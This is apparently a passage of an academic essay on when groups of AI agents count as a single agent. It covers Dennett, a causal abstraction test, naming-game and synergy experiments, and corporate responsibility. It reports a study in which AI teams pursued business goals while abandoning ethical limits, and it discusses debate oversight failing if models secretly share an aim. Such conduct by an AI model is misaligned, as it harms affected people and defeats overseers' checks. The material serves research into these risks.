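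A panel of AI agents would combine these kinds of hardware. Electronics would run each reviewer, and the arrangement between the reviewers would run the panel. This makes an AI group agent seem less strange, but it also suggests that the panel may be a single AI system whose parts vote. That description is better if each reviewer only gives a single answer. If the reviewers are themselves agents and the panel also meets the conditions for agency, the panel is a group agent.

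The basic voting panel falls short of group agency because it keeps no record and does nothing beyond giving a verdict, and a panel of near-identical copies rarely has a view of its own. A managed team with a dictatorial lead does not need a group view, though it would be a better candidate if a fixed rule bound the lead to its subagents' judgments. An open network is further from group agency than either. Moltbook combines agents' votes into scores for posts, but it has no procedure for turning those scores into a consistent set of judgments that the agents then act on. Agents from a few repair firms could set up such a procedure to decide which jobs to take, but any group agent would then be their small consortium, not the network.

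## A causal test for when a group behaves as one agent

If a panel's goal and record predict its next decision better than facts about its reviewers do, that is a reason to call the panel an agent. The idea that prediction can settle whether something is an agent comes mostly from Daniel Dennett. In 2026, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond turned it into a mathematical test for groups.

### The intentional stance

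Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we reason from what it is made of, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. This lets us predict that a chess computer won't take your knight if it would then lose its rook, which hardly anyone could do from its wiring.

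Dennett's view that anything we can extensively predict in this way is an agent seems to count too many things as agents. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that this adds no predictive power, since we already knew the lectern wouldn't move and made up its beliefs to fit.

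Dennett argues that whether something is an agent does not depend on how clever the observer is. He imagines Martians who can predict human behaviour particle by particle, and so foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed something real. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes this more exact. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Describing a picture made of 900 dots may take 900 entries, or only "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a short list of exceptions.

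An engineer with a complete log of an AI panel is in much the same position as the Martians. The engineer may be able to explain from the log why the panel blocked a patch, but the log doesn't record that the panel would still have blocked it if different reviewers had found different faults.

List accepts the interpretivist method but not the interpretivist definition, on which anything that can be successfully interpreted as an agent is one. On his realist view, an agent must actually meet the three conditions for agency, however well the interpretation works. The gap may be small in practice. Dennett notes that a simple thermostat could regulate a water tank as easily as a room, but one with eyes, a choice of fuels and some knowledge of geography could do its job only with a complicated inner organisation that reflects its surroundings.

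The dispute affects what evidence to collect about groups. In *Explaining collective agency*, Corver (2025) objects to treating a collective as a black box and argues that the main evidence for its beliefs and goals should be the intentional states of the members involved in its internal processes.

### An agent in a causal game

Jørgensen and colleagues keep the box closed and look only at behaviour, though they don't claim that this is all there is to agency.

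The test starts with a causal game, a diagram in which arrows connect decisions, chance events and payoffs. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value from the variables that feed into it. A decision's mechanism is the player's policy. Mechanisms can depend on one another, because a player may adopt a new policy when the payoffs or another player's policy change. An intervention sets one or more mechanisms by hand, and the model then gives the result.

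They count a decision rule as an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Their main standard of rationality is the best response, a policy with the highest expected utility given everything else in the game. The rule must meet this standard in every possible setting of the other mechanisms, including settings that never occur. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues take a close view in *Agency from a causal perspective*, where an agent acts as if it were trying to steer the world in a particular direction.

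The definition has the lectern problem again, because if a utility function gives every outcome the same number, any behaviour is a best response to it and everything is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent, which must also behave differently, given the same observations, in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A thermostat that switches on a heater whenever the room falls below 19°C doesn't meet this condition. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an agent that wanted warmth would learn to leave it off, but the thermostat still switches it on. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* excludes thermostats in another way, by allowing talk of beliefs and wants only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common.

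The test uses two models, a detailed one that contains every member and a coarse one that replaces the group with a single player. A translation between them specifies which detailed variables make up each coarse variable, and which change to the group corresponds to a given intervention on the members. We can then intervene in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the coarse model. The coarse model is a valid abstraction if both methods give the same result for every permitted intervention, and when there is no intervention. If the single player in a valid coarse model is an agent, the group is a collective agent.

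### Neither part wants the reward

The first example is the actor-critic learner, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its utility depends only on its accuracy. The actor chooses whichever action the critic rates highest, so neither part aims at reward.

Suppose such a program shows a reader either a quiz or a news story, and earns a reward when the reader clicks. The quiz makes the reader curious 90% of the time and the story 20% of the time. Curious readers click 80% of the time and others 10%. The probability of a click is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 for the quiz and 0.24 for the story. The critic learns these figures and the actor picks the quiz. If the click rates are swapped, so that curious readers click 10% of the time and others 80%, the probabilities become 0.17 for the quiz and 0.66 for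 the story, and the actor switches to the story.

A coarse model with one agent that maximises reward makes the same choice in both cases, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it does so for any such probabilities. The incentive to influence the reader's mood belongs to this agent. This explains why the whole program seems to have that incentive, even though a standard method for reading incentives off a diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic does.

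The proof covers only interventions that the coarse model can represent. If an engineer froze the critic's predictions at false values, the actor would follow them and the program would stop maximising reward, so the pair is one agent only as long as the critic keeps learning. The coarse model can't represent this intervention because it doesn't include the critic.

### Countries that vote on pollution

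The second example treats countries as possible agents. Each country's citizens vote on how much to pollute. The coarse model ignores the citizens and gives each country a utility of

Aq − Bq² − DQ²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all countries. A measures how much the country gains from polluting, B how quickly the gains run out, and D how much it minds the total. If every country makes its best response to the others, then

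Q = ½ × (sum of A/B) ÷ (1 + sum of D/B)

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

Suppose two countries each have A = 4, B = 1 and D = 0.5. Their total emissions are ½ × 8 ÷ 2 = 2, so each emits 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. A tax then lowers the first country's A to 2.

| | First country | Second country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After the tax | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The second country pollutes more because the lower total makes extra pollution less harmful to it, even though nothing about its own citizens has changed. If real votes came out at 0.25 and 1.25, that would be some evidence that the countries behave as agents with these goals.

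Jørgensen and colleagues ran a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens. They lowered individual citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts and trained a neural network to translate these changes into new values of A/B for the countries. They then used the coarse model to predict pollution in 500 new cases, and compared it with a baseline that predicted no change. The errors are averages over the cases, added up across the five countries.

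| Voting rule | How each country decides | Error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty pay, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | Each citizen names a level and the middle one wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | A citizen drawn at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

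The first result was guaranteed, apart from errors in training the network, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the coarse model assumes. The country is therefore an agent by construction. The median result is more informative because it was not guaranteed. Under the random dictator, the coarse model did worse than a prediction of no change.

A country with a random dictator acts coherently on any one draw, because it perfectly pursues one citizen's preferences. But its goal changes with the draw, so an observer who doesn't know who was drawn can't predict what it will do. If the same citizen decided every time, the country would pass the test easily, though its goal would just be that citizen's. The test therefore doesn't show whether a group's goal differs from its members' goals, which is what worries Jørgensen and colleagues about AI systems. A group can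 also pass even if we can explain it through its members, since the country that passes exactly is just a sum of its citizens' preferences.

The good results are also weaker evidence of rationality than they look. The network took as input the changes to every citizen in every country and could give each country any A/B, with only D/B fixed beforehand. For any pollution levels, there are values of A that reproduce them. In the example with two countries, levels of 3 and 0 follow from A = 9 and A = 3. The network could therefore have learned to fit even a rule under which countries polluted more as their citizens came to want less pollution, provided the rule was regular enough. A stricter translation would make each country's A depend only on its own citizens. The second country's move from 1 to 1.25 would then be a prediction that could fail. Jørgensen and colleagues leave such restrictions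 to be decided case by case.

### Parts that respond to nothing

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, a group isn't a non-trivial agent in the coarse model if every part has a fixed policy, meaning one that stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms. For example, a group of a hundred thermostats wouldn't learn to leave a heater off after it was rewired.

One condition is that every setting of the coarse model's mechanisms corresponds to some possible change in the detailed model. The other is that the coarse model preserves the distinctions the parts observe. If it recorded only that the house was cold, while the thermostats could detect which room was cold, the house might seem to change its policy when a different room had cooled down.

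The result could be useful for safety. In debate, a proposed method of overseeing AI, two models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. This works only if the models aren't secretly pursuing a common aim, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that theorems like this one could help rule that out.

It is less clear how to apply the theorem to language models. Once training ends, a model's weights are fixed, so it responds to the same text in the same way apart from some randomness. If we count everything in its context as an observation, it has a fixed policy, like the thermostat. If we instead count its instructions and what it has learned about its tools as part of what determines its policy, the policy changes all the time. Both ways of drawing the diagram are defensible, so a developer could reach either verdict about the same system.

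### What the verdict depends on

The test's result also depends on what we count as rational. Suppose two coding agents must each choose between an old file format and a new one. They share a utility function, which is 1 if both choose the old format, 2 if both choose the new one and 0 if their choices differ. Each agent's best response is to match the other's choice, so they could settle on either format. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose the new one. The coarse model therefore gives a different answer from the detailed one, and the pair isn't a collective agent even though its members share a utility function.

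Now suppose each agent chooses as if the other will adapt to its choice. Both then choose the new format, and the pair passes the test. Jørgensen and colleagues call this way of choosing first mover rationality. They note that different standards of rationality may suit AI agents that interact with copies of themselves or can read one another's parameters. For example, ten copies of one model might each reason that the others will choose as it does. Whether they are one agent would then depend on how they reason about one another, which their developers may not know.

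On List's view, a group that passes the test may still not be an agent, because the test doesn't check for states that represent the world. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests for such states in a single language-model agent that navigates a grid. The researchers measured how well the agent reached its goal when the grid changed. They also probed the model's internal activity and recovered the agent's position, the goal's location and several planned steps. The equivalent in a group might be its shared notes and messages, which are easier to read than a model's internal activity. If a team's notes tracked the state of its task, and altering a note changed what the team did, that would partly satisfy both List and Corver.

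Nobody has reported running the causal test on language-model agents. Jørgensen and colleagues only propose applying it to debates and to networks that might develop goals of their own. They warn that the causal models describe systems that have settled into an equilibrium, whereas agents that learn at the same time can cycle without settling. Experiments on groups of language models have more often measured other properties, such as synergy, which *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) treats as a structural relation between parts and whole.

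### One theory for every level

Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, wants a theory of agents made up of agents, such as states made up of citizens. Kulveit uses Dennett's stances as a working test for when a collective is an agent, but thinks the field lacks good mathematics for the relations between a collective and its members. Kulveit wants the theory to use the same kind of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would fail this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also represent goals and beliefs, and describe conflicts such as a group gaining agency at its members' expense.

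The causal framework meets the first demand, since a citizen and a country are both decision rules in a causal game. It represents goals as utility functions but includes little about beliefs. It also seems poorly suited to conflict between a group and its members, because the coarse model replaces the members with the group instead of including both. For example, a company that tries to make its employees more loyal is hard to describe if the company and the employees never appear in the same model.

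Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) meet the first demand differently in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which studies the parts of a single network. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes it favours. To combine agents, they raise each member's probability for an outcome to a power that reflects the member's weight, multiply the results, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1 across all outcomes. The composite is also a probability distribution, so it can join a larger composite.

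A member benefits from joining if the outcomes it favours become more likely on balance. Its score is the average logarithm of its own probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose two equally weighted members both give 90% to the first of three outcomes. One gives 8% to the second and 2% to the third, and the other does the reverse. The composite gives about 92%, 4% and 4%. Each member's score rises from −0.375 to −0.360, so both benefit. If we average their probabilities instead, each score falls to −0.417.

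Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off. They compare it to a random dictator because it amounts to picking one member to decide, with a probability equal to that member's weight. Under their own rule, everyone can gain, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. They also note that a member can benefit without all of its parts benefiting. These results give a precise sense in which a group can be good for its members, which Kulveit wants, but they don't show whether the group would change its behaviour if its circumstances changed.

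A reader's comment on Kulveit's post offers a much simpler model, in which two agents can have intentions individually but not collectively. Each agent chooses heads, tails or a coin flip. If both flip, each might have a reason, such as believing that the other will exploit any predictable choice. But no preference over the four possible results could make flipping the uniquely best choice for the pair, because the pair could always do at least as well by picking a result outright.

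### Testing a team, a panel and a network

Anyone testing a managed team should name its supposed goal before the test, because it is too easy to find a goal that fits the results afterwards. For the team that compares how six countries license nuclear reactors, the goal might be an accurate comparison at the lowest cost. The tester could then make the search tool return outdated pages about France. If the team is an agent with this goal, it should put more effort into researching France or find another source.

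A rival coarse model treats the lead as the only agent and the subagents as its tools. It would often make the same predictions, so the tester also needs changes that the lead can't see. For instance, the subagents might share notes that the lead never reads. If the Canada subagent found a good French source and shared it in those notes, and the team kept adapting in this way, the lead-only model would start to make wrong predictions.

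A basic voting panel would probably fail the test, because the theorem about unresponsive parts applies if each member judges the insurance claim by a fixed standard and the theorem's two conditions hold. The panel that reviews patches has a better chance. A tester could arrange for blocked patches to go live after a day anyway. If the panel aims for sound software, it should look for another way to stop them. If it just keeps issuing verdicts, it is behaving like the thermostat. The tester could also compare voting rules, as in the pollution simulation. A panel that adopted one random member's verdict would be hard to predict if its members disagreed, but if they were near-identical copies, it would hardly matter which member was picked.

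An open network could pass the test for some changes and fail it for others. Suppose its goal is to get boilers mended at the lowest total cost. If one repair firm's costs go up, its agent will quote higher prices and households' agents will turn to other firms, as a single agent with that goal would arrange. But if all but one of the firms leave, the remaining firm may raise its prices and leave some boilers broken that it could have mended cheaply, which the coarse model would not predict. A tester would have trouble finding even a partial success on Moltbook, because many agents pasted the same text under every post regardless of what the others did.

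## Experiments on what groups of language models do that their members do not

Researchers who experiment on groups of language models usually compare a group with a single copy of the same model rather than run the causal test. They report what only the group does and often call it emergence, a term that covers findings of very different strength.

Some findings show only group patterns, like a traffic jam that creeps backwards although every driver is trying to go forwards. Others show complementary coordination, as when one of two people carrying a sofa lifts higher because the other has stooped. A group can do either without being an agent. To pursue a goal of its own, it would have to find another way to the same result when the first was blocked, which is Pettit's purposive flexibility applied to the group.

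### Agreeing on a name

Researchers use the naming game to study how conventions can arise without anyone deciding on them. Players meet in random pairs, and each picks a name from the same list. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Then everyone moves on to new partners.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with 24 copies of one model and a list of ten letters. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent could see its last five games, but the prompt didn't mention a population or ask for agreement across it. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. With all but the oldest Llama, the whole population was using a single letter within 15 rounds of 24 pairings each. Populations of 200 agreed about as quickly.

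When the only options were Q and M, populations of Llama 3.1 agents tended to settle on M. Yet an individual agent that had not yet played showed no statistically significant preference, choosing M 50.8% of the time.

The reason lies in how the agents respond to earlier matches and mismatches. After a match they nearly always repeat the name, and after a mismatch they nearly always switch. But an agent that plays M and meets Q, then switches to Q and meets M, goes back to M 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the mirror-image history goes back to Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third game, 56.3% of choices are M, so agents meet M more often, match on it more often and keep using it.

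The individual agents show no bias before they play, but every copy of the model already has a tendency to favour M that only certain experiences bring out. It is therefore a little misleading to say that the agents individually have no bias.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have read about the naming game during training and be reproducing its known outcome. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the strength and direction of the collective bias vary from model to model, which memorised text would not easily explain. That isn't decisive, because different models also have different training data. Better evidence is that agents change letters after a mismatch, which an agent that had merely memorised the winning letter would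 have no reason to do. An agent might have learned from its training data to repeat a name that works and drop one that fails, but the population's agreement would still depend on how the agents' games went.

### When a larger group reverses the choice

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how the outcome changes with the number of agents. Running thousands of copies of a model would be very slow, so they worked out how likely the model was to choose each word after every possible memory. With two words and up to five remembered games, there are 1,365 possible memories. They stored the probabilities in a table and used it to choose each agent's moves in simulations of large populations. The results closely matched those from runs with actual models.

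The experiments tested eleven pairs of words on populations of Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 agents, with only one model in each population. Some populations exaggerated the agents' initial preference, some reversed it, and others developed a preference when the agents had none. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" over "his", while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies.

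Larger populations were also more predictable. GPT-4o agents start out neutral between "White" and "African", and populations that reached agreement chose as follows:

| Number of agents | Share of runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few lucky early matches can decide the result, but in a large one such luck mostly cancels out, and the result depends on how agents respond to a mix of matches and mismatches. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who has tested one or ten copies of a model may therefore have a poor idea of what a thousand will do. "Misalignment" in the paper's title means a gap between what the agents prefer at first and what the group settles on, not a conflict with human values.

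Much simpler programs can reach agreement too. In the classic naming game, as Flint and colleagues describe it, each program keeps a list of words. One program says a word from its list, and if the other knows the word, both delete all their other words. If not, the other adds the word to its list. These rules are enough to produce a shared convention, and with a small built-in bias they also produce exaggerated preferences. Flint and colleagues know of no model this simple in which preferences appeared from nothing or reversed, so groups of language models do behave in new ways.

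But those new behaviors give little support to the idea that the population is a group agent. The table of 1,365 memories records how a single model behaves. That table and the random pairing are enough to reproduce what the population does, so attributing a goal to the population would explain nothing more.

### Information that two signals carry only together

Agents that settle on one word all do the same thing. A group would look more like a team if its members did different things that fit together, and researchers have tried to detect this using synergy, a quantity from information theory.

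Synergy is information that two sources provide together but neither provides alone. For example, a staircase light may have a switch at each end, where flipping either switch changes the light. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, knowing the position of only one doesn't help you predict whether the light is on, but if you know both positions, you can be certain. Each switch alone gives 0 bits of information about the light and the two together give 1 bit, all of which is synergy. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) gives depth perception as a natural example, because it depends on combining what the two eyes see.

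Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

total information = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic

Two identical thermometers in one room are redundant, since either one gives all the information that both do. Information is unique if only one source has it. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. Synergistic information is hard to measure because there are several ways to calculate the four parts, and some of these methods rest on incompatible requirements.

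### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many of them there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 104, ten agents that always guess alike can reach 100 or 110 but never 104, so some of them have to guess differently from the rest.

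Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules and advice to keep guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents had personas and instructions to think about what the others might guess.

For one measure of synergy, Riedl took two agents at a time and calculated how much information about their next guesses was available from their current guesses together but not from either guess alone. Riedl also measured how well the guesses of any three agents predicted the group's next error, and whether agents differed in lasting ways, for example by always guessing low.

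| | Plain | Personas | Personas, thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |
| Lasting differences between agents | Least | More | Most |
| Rate of success | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Riedl's results are less clear than the paper's conclusion that the right prompt can turn a mere collection of agents into an integrated, "goal-directed unit". Synergy between pairs was least common in the groups that supposedly became most integrated. In those groups, a third agent's guesses added almost nothing to what the best pair already revealed, so the groups' stability seems to come from agents aligning with the same feedback. Riedl also instructed these agents to "complement the group", so it is less surprising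 that they took different roles.

The findings also depend on the method of analysis. The main analysis sorted guesses into two categories. When Riedl used three, one correction for trends showed synergy between pairs in every condition except the one where agents thought about others, while another showed it only in that condition. Riedl prefers the second correction because it removes what independent agents would have done anyway. That is a sensible reason, but a robust effect would ideally appear under both.

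Coordination may have helped. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. This fits the idea that a good team needs a common aim as well as different contributions. Groups built on larger models from Meta, Google and Alibaba also showed synergy, while groups built on a small Llama model mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

### How people play the same game

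*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared how players adjusted their guesses in groups of language models and in human groups of 2 to 17 players. In half the games, players were told how far off the group's total was.

The models overreacted. Going by the average response, if the total was 20 too high, a human group lowered it by about 15 and a group of models by about 28. This is consistent with each agent trying to correct too much of the error itself. People also kept the same number more often. In groups of 10 to 17, about a fifth of the human players kept one number for a whole game, which gave the others less to adjust to. No model did this in any condition.

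Human groups usually improved from one game to the next, while the models hardly did. But DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer rounds than people in some versions of the game when it reasoned step by step. All the models tested are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the size of the gap between humans and models may be out of date. Agents that differ don't automatically complement one another. Groups that mixed different models did especially badly when they learned the size of the error, and mixed groups with four or more players never finished before the 15-round limit.

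A well-coordinated group can still be a poor way to do the job. One agent in control of the total could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. To detect a benefit from collaboration, *Towards a Science of Collective AI* proposes dividing the group's performance by that of the best single agent with the same resources. If a team solves 66 problems and the best single agent with equal computing power solves 60, the ratio is 1.1, so the team has benefited from collaboration. A high ratio would show that the arrangement is efficient, but not whose goal the team was pursuing.

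### Whether a group has restored a goal of its own

In every round of the number game, the total is wrong and the group has to correct it, so Maini and colleagues come fairly close to measuring how well a group restores its aim after a small setback. However, every agent already has that aim. Riedl, for example, prompts each agent to help its group reach the mystery number. If the total improves, the agents' own goals and the feedback are enough to explain why.

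Ashery and colleagues disturbed their populations more directly. Once all the agents had agreed on a name, they introduced some that always used the other one. The share needed to convert the population ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. The failure of smaller minorities to convert the rest doesn't show that the population was defending its convention, since a marble also rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a gentle push. The agents had no other means of defence, such as refusing to play with the newcomers, so the experiment couldn't have revealed any flexibility.

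As of early December 2026, researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that disturbs a group of language models to see whether it would resume pursuing an aim that none of its members had. One could start from Hammond and colleagues' moderation bots, which might together shift users' political views although none of them aims to. An experimenter could change the site so that the bots' usual selection of posts no longer shifted users' views but engagement stayed the same. If the bots then found a different selection that shifted views the same way, and kept doing so after further changes, one could reasonably suspect a group goal. If the shift stopped, it was probably a side effect.

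### From emergence to agency

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that fairly simple agents can produce more advanced abilities by interacting with one another, with people and with their surroundings. They say this allows the whole system to have "a type of (collective) agency".

By Miehling and colleagues' own definition, an agent must generate actions directed at an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A population playing the naming game has no obvious objective beyond those of its members, and nothing in it represents what would happen if the population chose one word over another. A managed team that keeps a shared plan and revises it when a tool fails is a much better candidate. Miehling and colleagues may be right that interaction can produce a collective agent, but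 an emergent pattern alone doesn't show that it has.

Similarly, in *Boids*, a well-known simulation of flocking, each simulated bird follows fixed rules about its neighbours (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026, *Conversable Complexity*). Those rules are enough to explain why the flock turns, even though it can look as if the flock decided to.

Markets are harder to rule out as group agents because they correct some disturbances. But they may stop when this is no longer profitable, as in the market for boiler repairs. Traders' incentives explain both why markets correct disturbances and why they stop.

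Synergy doesn't show that a group is an agent either. The two staircase switches have a full bit of synergy about the light, but nobody would call them an agent. Riedl also warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, because it can arise in very simple systems.

### Artificial social facts

*From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (Bülbül, 2026) offers a more modest way to describe these results. The sociologist Émile Durkheim used the term "social facts" for regularities that exist outside any individual and constrain what individuals do. A language is an example, since none of us invented our own and we have to use it to be understood. Bülbül defines an "artificial social fact" as a collective pattern that arises from repeated interactions among artificial agents, cannot be reduced to any single agent's behaviour, and can then shape the behaviour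 of other agents.

The conventions in the naming game seem to fit the definition. A new agent joining a population that had agreed on M might begin with Q, but it would lose points and almost certainly switch. M is the convention because of how all the agents behave together, not because of any single agent's behaviour, and the definition allows for this.

Bülbül doesn't conclude that the agents have a society, and warns against assuming that a phrase such as "I trust you" means the same from a program as from a person. The concept doesn't imply a group agent either. English, for example, constrains everyone who speaks it but has no goals.

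### Patterns in a team, a panel and a network

Synergy is easy to find in a managed team. For example, a lead agent asked whether Canada or France licenses reactors faster needs both subagents' reports, because neither report contains the answer alone. Riedl and Rosas hold that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can supply only redundant information, but copies of one model can supply different information if they have read different documents. However, the synergy is in the reports, so a single agent that read both would have the same information.

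The members of a basic voting panel of near-identical copies mostly supply the same information. The results of Flint and colleagues suggest that the panel's size could matter if its members exchange views in pairs before they vote. A developer might test three agents, deploy thirty and get the opposite verdict on the same insurance claim. The effect may be weaker than in the naming game, because the panel's members are supposed to get the answer right, while the game rewards agreement for its own sake. Even a complete reversal would be a group pattern, which is not evidence that the panel wanted that verdict.

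In an open network, agents may influence one another more than the studies of Moltbook suggest. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents*, examined a year of activity by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social platform whose users are all language-model agents with memories. The agents tended to follow others whose posts already resembled their own. Connected agents then became about six times more alike over a year, including those that had started without a written personality. They may have influenced one another, but agents on Chirper.ai can also look up trending posts, and those that read the same posts might grow alike without responding to each other. Either way, like-minded agents end up clustered together, which can happen without the network having any goal.

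## Whether the agent is the company that runs the system

Many managed teams of AI agents work inside a company, and List already counts some companies as group agents. So if such a team appears to pursue a goal, the agent pursuing it may be the company rather than the team. The AI agents would then be new parts of an existing group agent, much like newly hired clerks.

The philosopher Peter French's theory of the corporation seems to allow the company to be the agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) explains that French thought a corporation is an agent because its organisation chart and decision rules combine what individual people intend and do into a corporate decision. An AI agent could presumably fill a position on the chart. Velasquez objected that a corporation's intentions always originate in its members, and that the corporation only shapes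 them and carries them out. If so, the company isn't the agent either, and we have to trace what its AI teams do back to the people who set them to work.

### Tools, members or a hired agent

Suppose an energy company runs the team that compares how six countries license nuclear reactors. There are at least three ways to describe the team's place in the company:

| The team is | Comparison | What would support this description |
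|---|---|---|
| A tool of the company | A spreadsheet | The plans of the staff who use the team explain everything it does |
| A set of members of the company | Employees | The company's procedures give the agents' judgments weight in its decisions |
| A separate agent that the company hires | An outside research agency | The team keeps its own goals when it changes clients |

The team may be an agent rather than just the company's tool, even though the company sets its goal, because List's definition doesn't restrict where an agent's goals come from. A parent company can set its subsidiary's goals, and we may still need to treat the subsidiary as an agent to explain how it pursues them. By contrast, at a symposium that Facal (2026) summarises in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that agency in the philosophical sense includes pursuing one's own ends, whereas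 the goals of AI systems come from outside. Anandi Hattiangadi went further and denied that language models have beliefs or desires at all.

The company can also dissolve the team whenever it likes. This shows that the company controls the team, but not that the two are a single agent, since a parent company can close a subsidiary too. Selling the team would be a better test. If the team kept its notes and went on rejecting outdated sources even when its new owner wanted quick answers, its goals would depend little on either company. If it adopted the new owner's priorities, it would look more like a part of whichever company was running it.

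A team can be part of a company and still be an agent in its own right. List's examples of group agents include both courts and states, and a court is part of a state. To show that the company is the only group agent present, one would therefore have to show that its goals and procedures explain the team's behaviour so well that ascribing goals to the team adds nothing to the explanation.

### When a team departs from its instructions

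The best evidence for a separate agent would be a team whose aims conflicted with the company's. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Some teams acted as a consultancy proposing business solutions, and others as a software firm building products. The teams were better at achieving business goals but kept less closely to the ethical standards that developers train individual models to follow.

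The transcripts suggest that this happened because subagents concentrated on narrow parts of the problem and lost sight of ethical limits on the whole task, while agents that did respect the limits failed to correct those that didn't. A company that wanted to make money within those limits would therefore get something it didn't want. But the team was still pursuing the company's commercial aim rather than a rival one. It pursued that aim more effectively and dropped a constraint on it, a familiar failure in human organisations.

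A researcher could test whether the team of subagents has an aim that rivals the company's by repeating the ethical limits in every subagent's instructions. If the violations stopped, the fault would lie in how the company had divided the work. If the team kept finding new ways to bring about the same forbidden result, it would be harder to explain the team's behaviour by the company's goals.

### Groups of people and AI agents

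If AI agents can be members of a company, the company is a mixed group. The Institute for Ethics in AI's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, held in Oxford in July 2025, covered both mixed groups and the analogy between AI systems and group agents. The agenda included Kendy Hess on organisational structure as a kind of AI technology, Toni Erskine on how human, institutional and synthetic moral agency differ, and Justin Tiehen and Ariela Tubert on AI consciousness and collective agency. David Storrs-Fox asked whether a mixed group can be blameworthy, a question he had already outlined an answer to in an article.

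*How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, by Storrs-Fox, imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents work as engineers, managers and quality inspectors. We don't think a dog is guilty when it dirties a carpet, because it lacks moral understanding, and many philosophers think current AI systems lack it too. A company can have moral understanding through its human members, even if some of its work is done by AI agents. But Storrs-Fox argues that a company is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, which requires people to play an appropriate part in bringing it about.

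Suppose the energy company's research team sends its report straight to a purchasing agent, which orders an unsafe reactor component. The company has a human ethics committee, but the committee never sees the orders. On Storrs-Fox's view, the company may not be culpable for the order, however bad the consequences. Adding a person to the chain might not help if that person had no power to intervene. *Find the Gap* warns that the staff of a heavily automated organisation may be unable to respond properly even to the people it has harmed.

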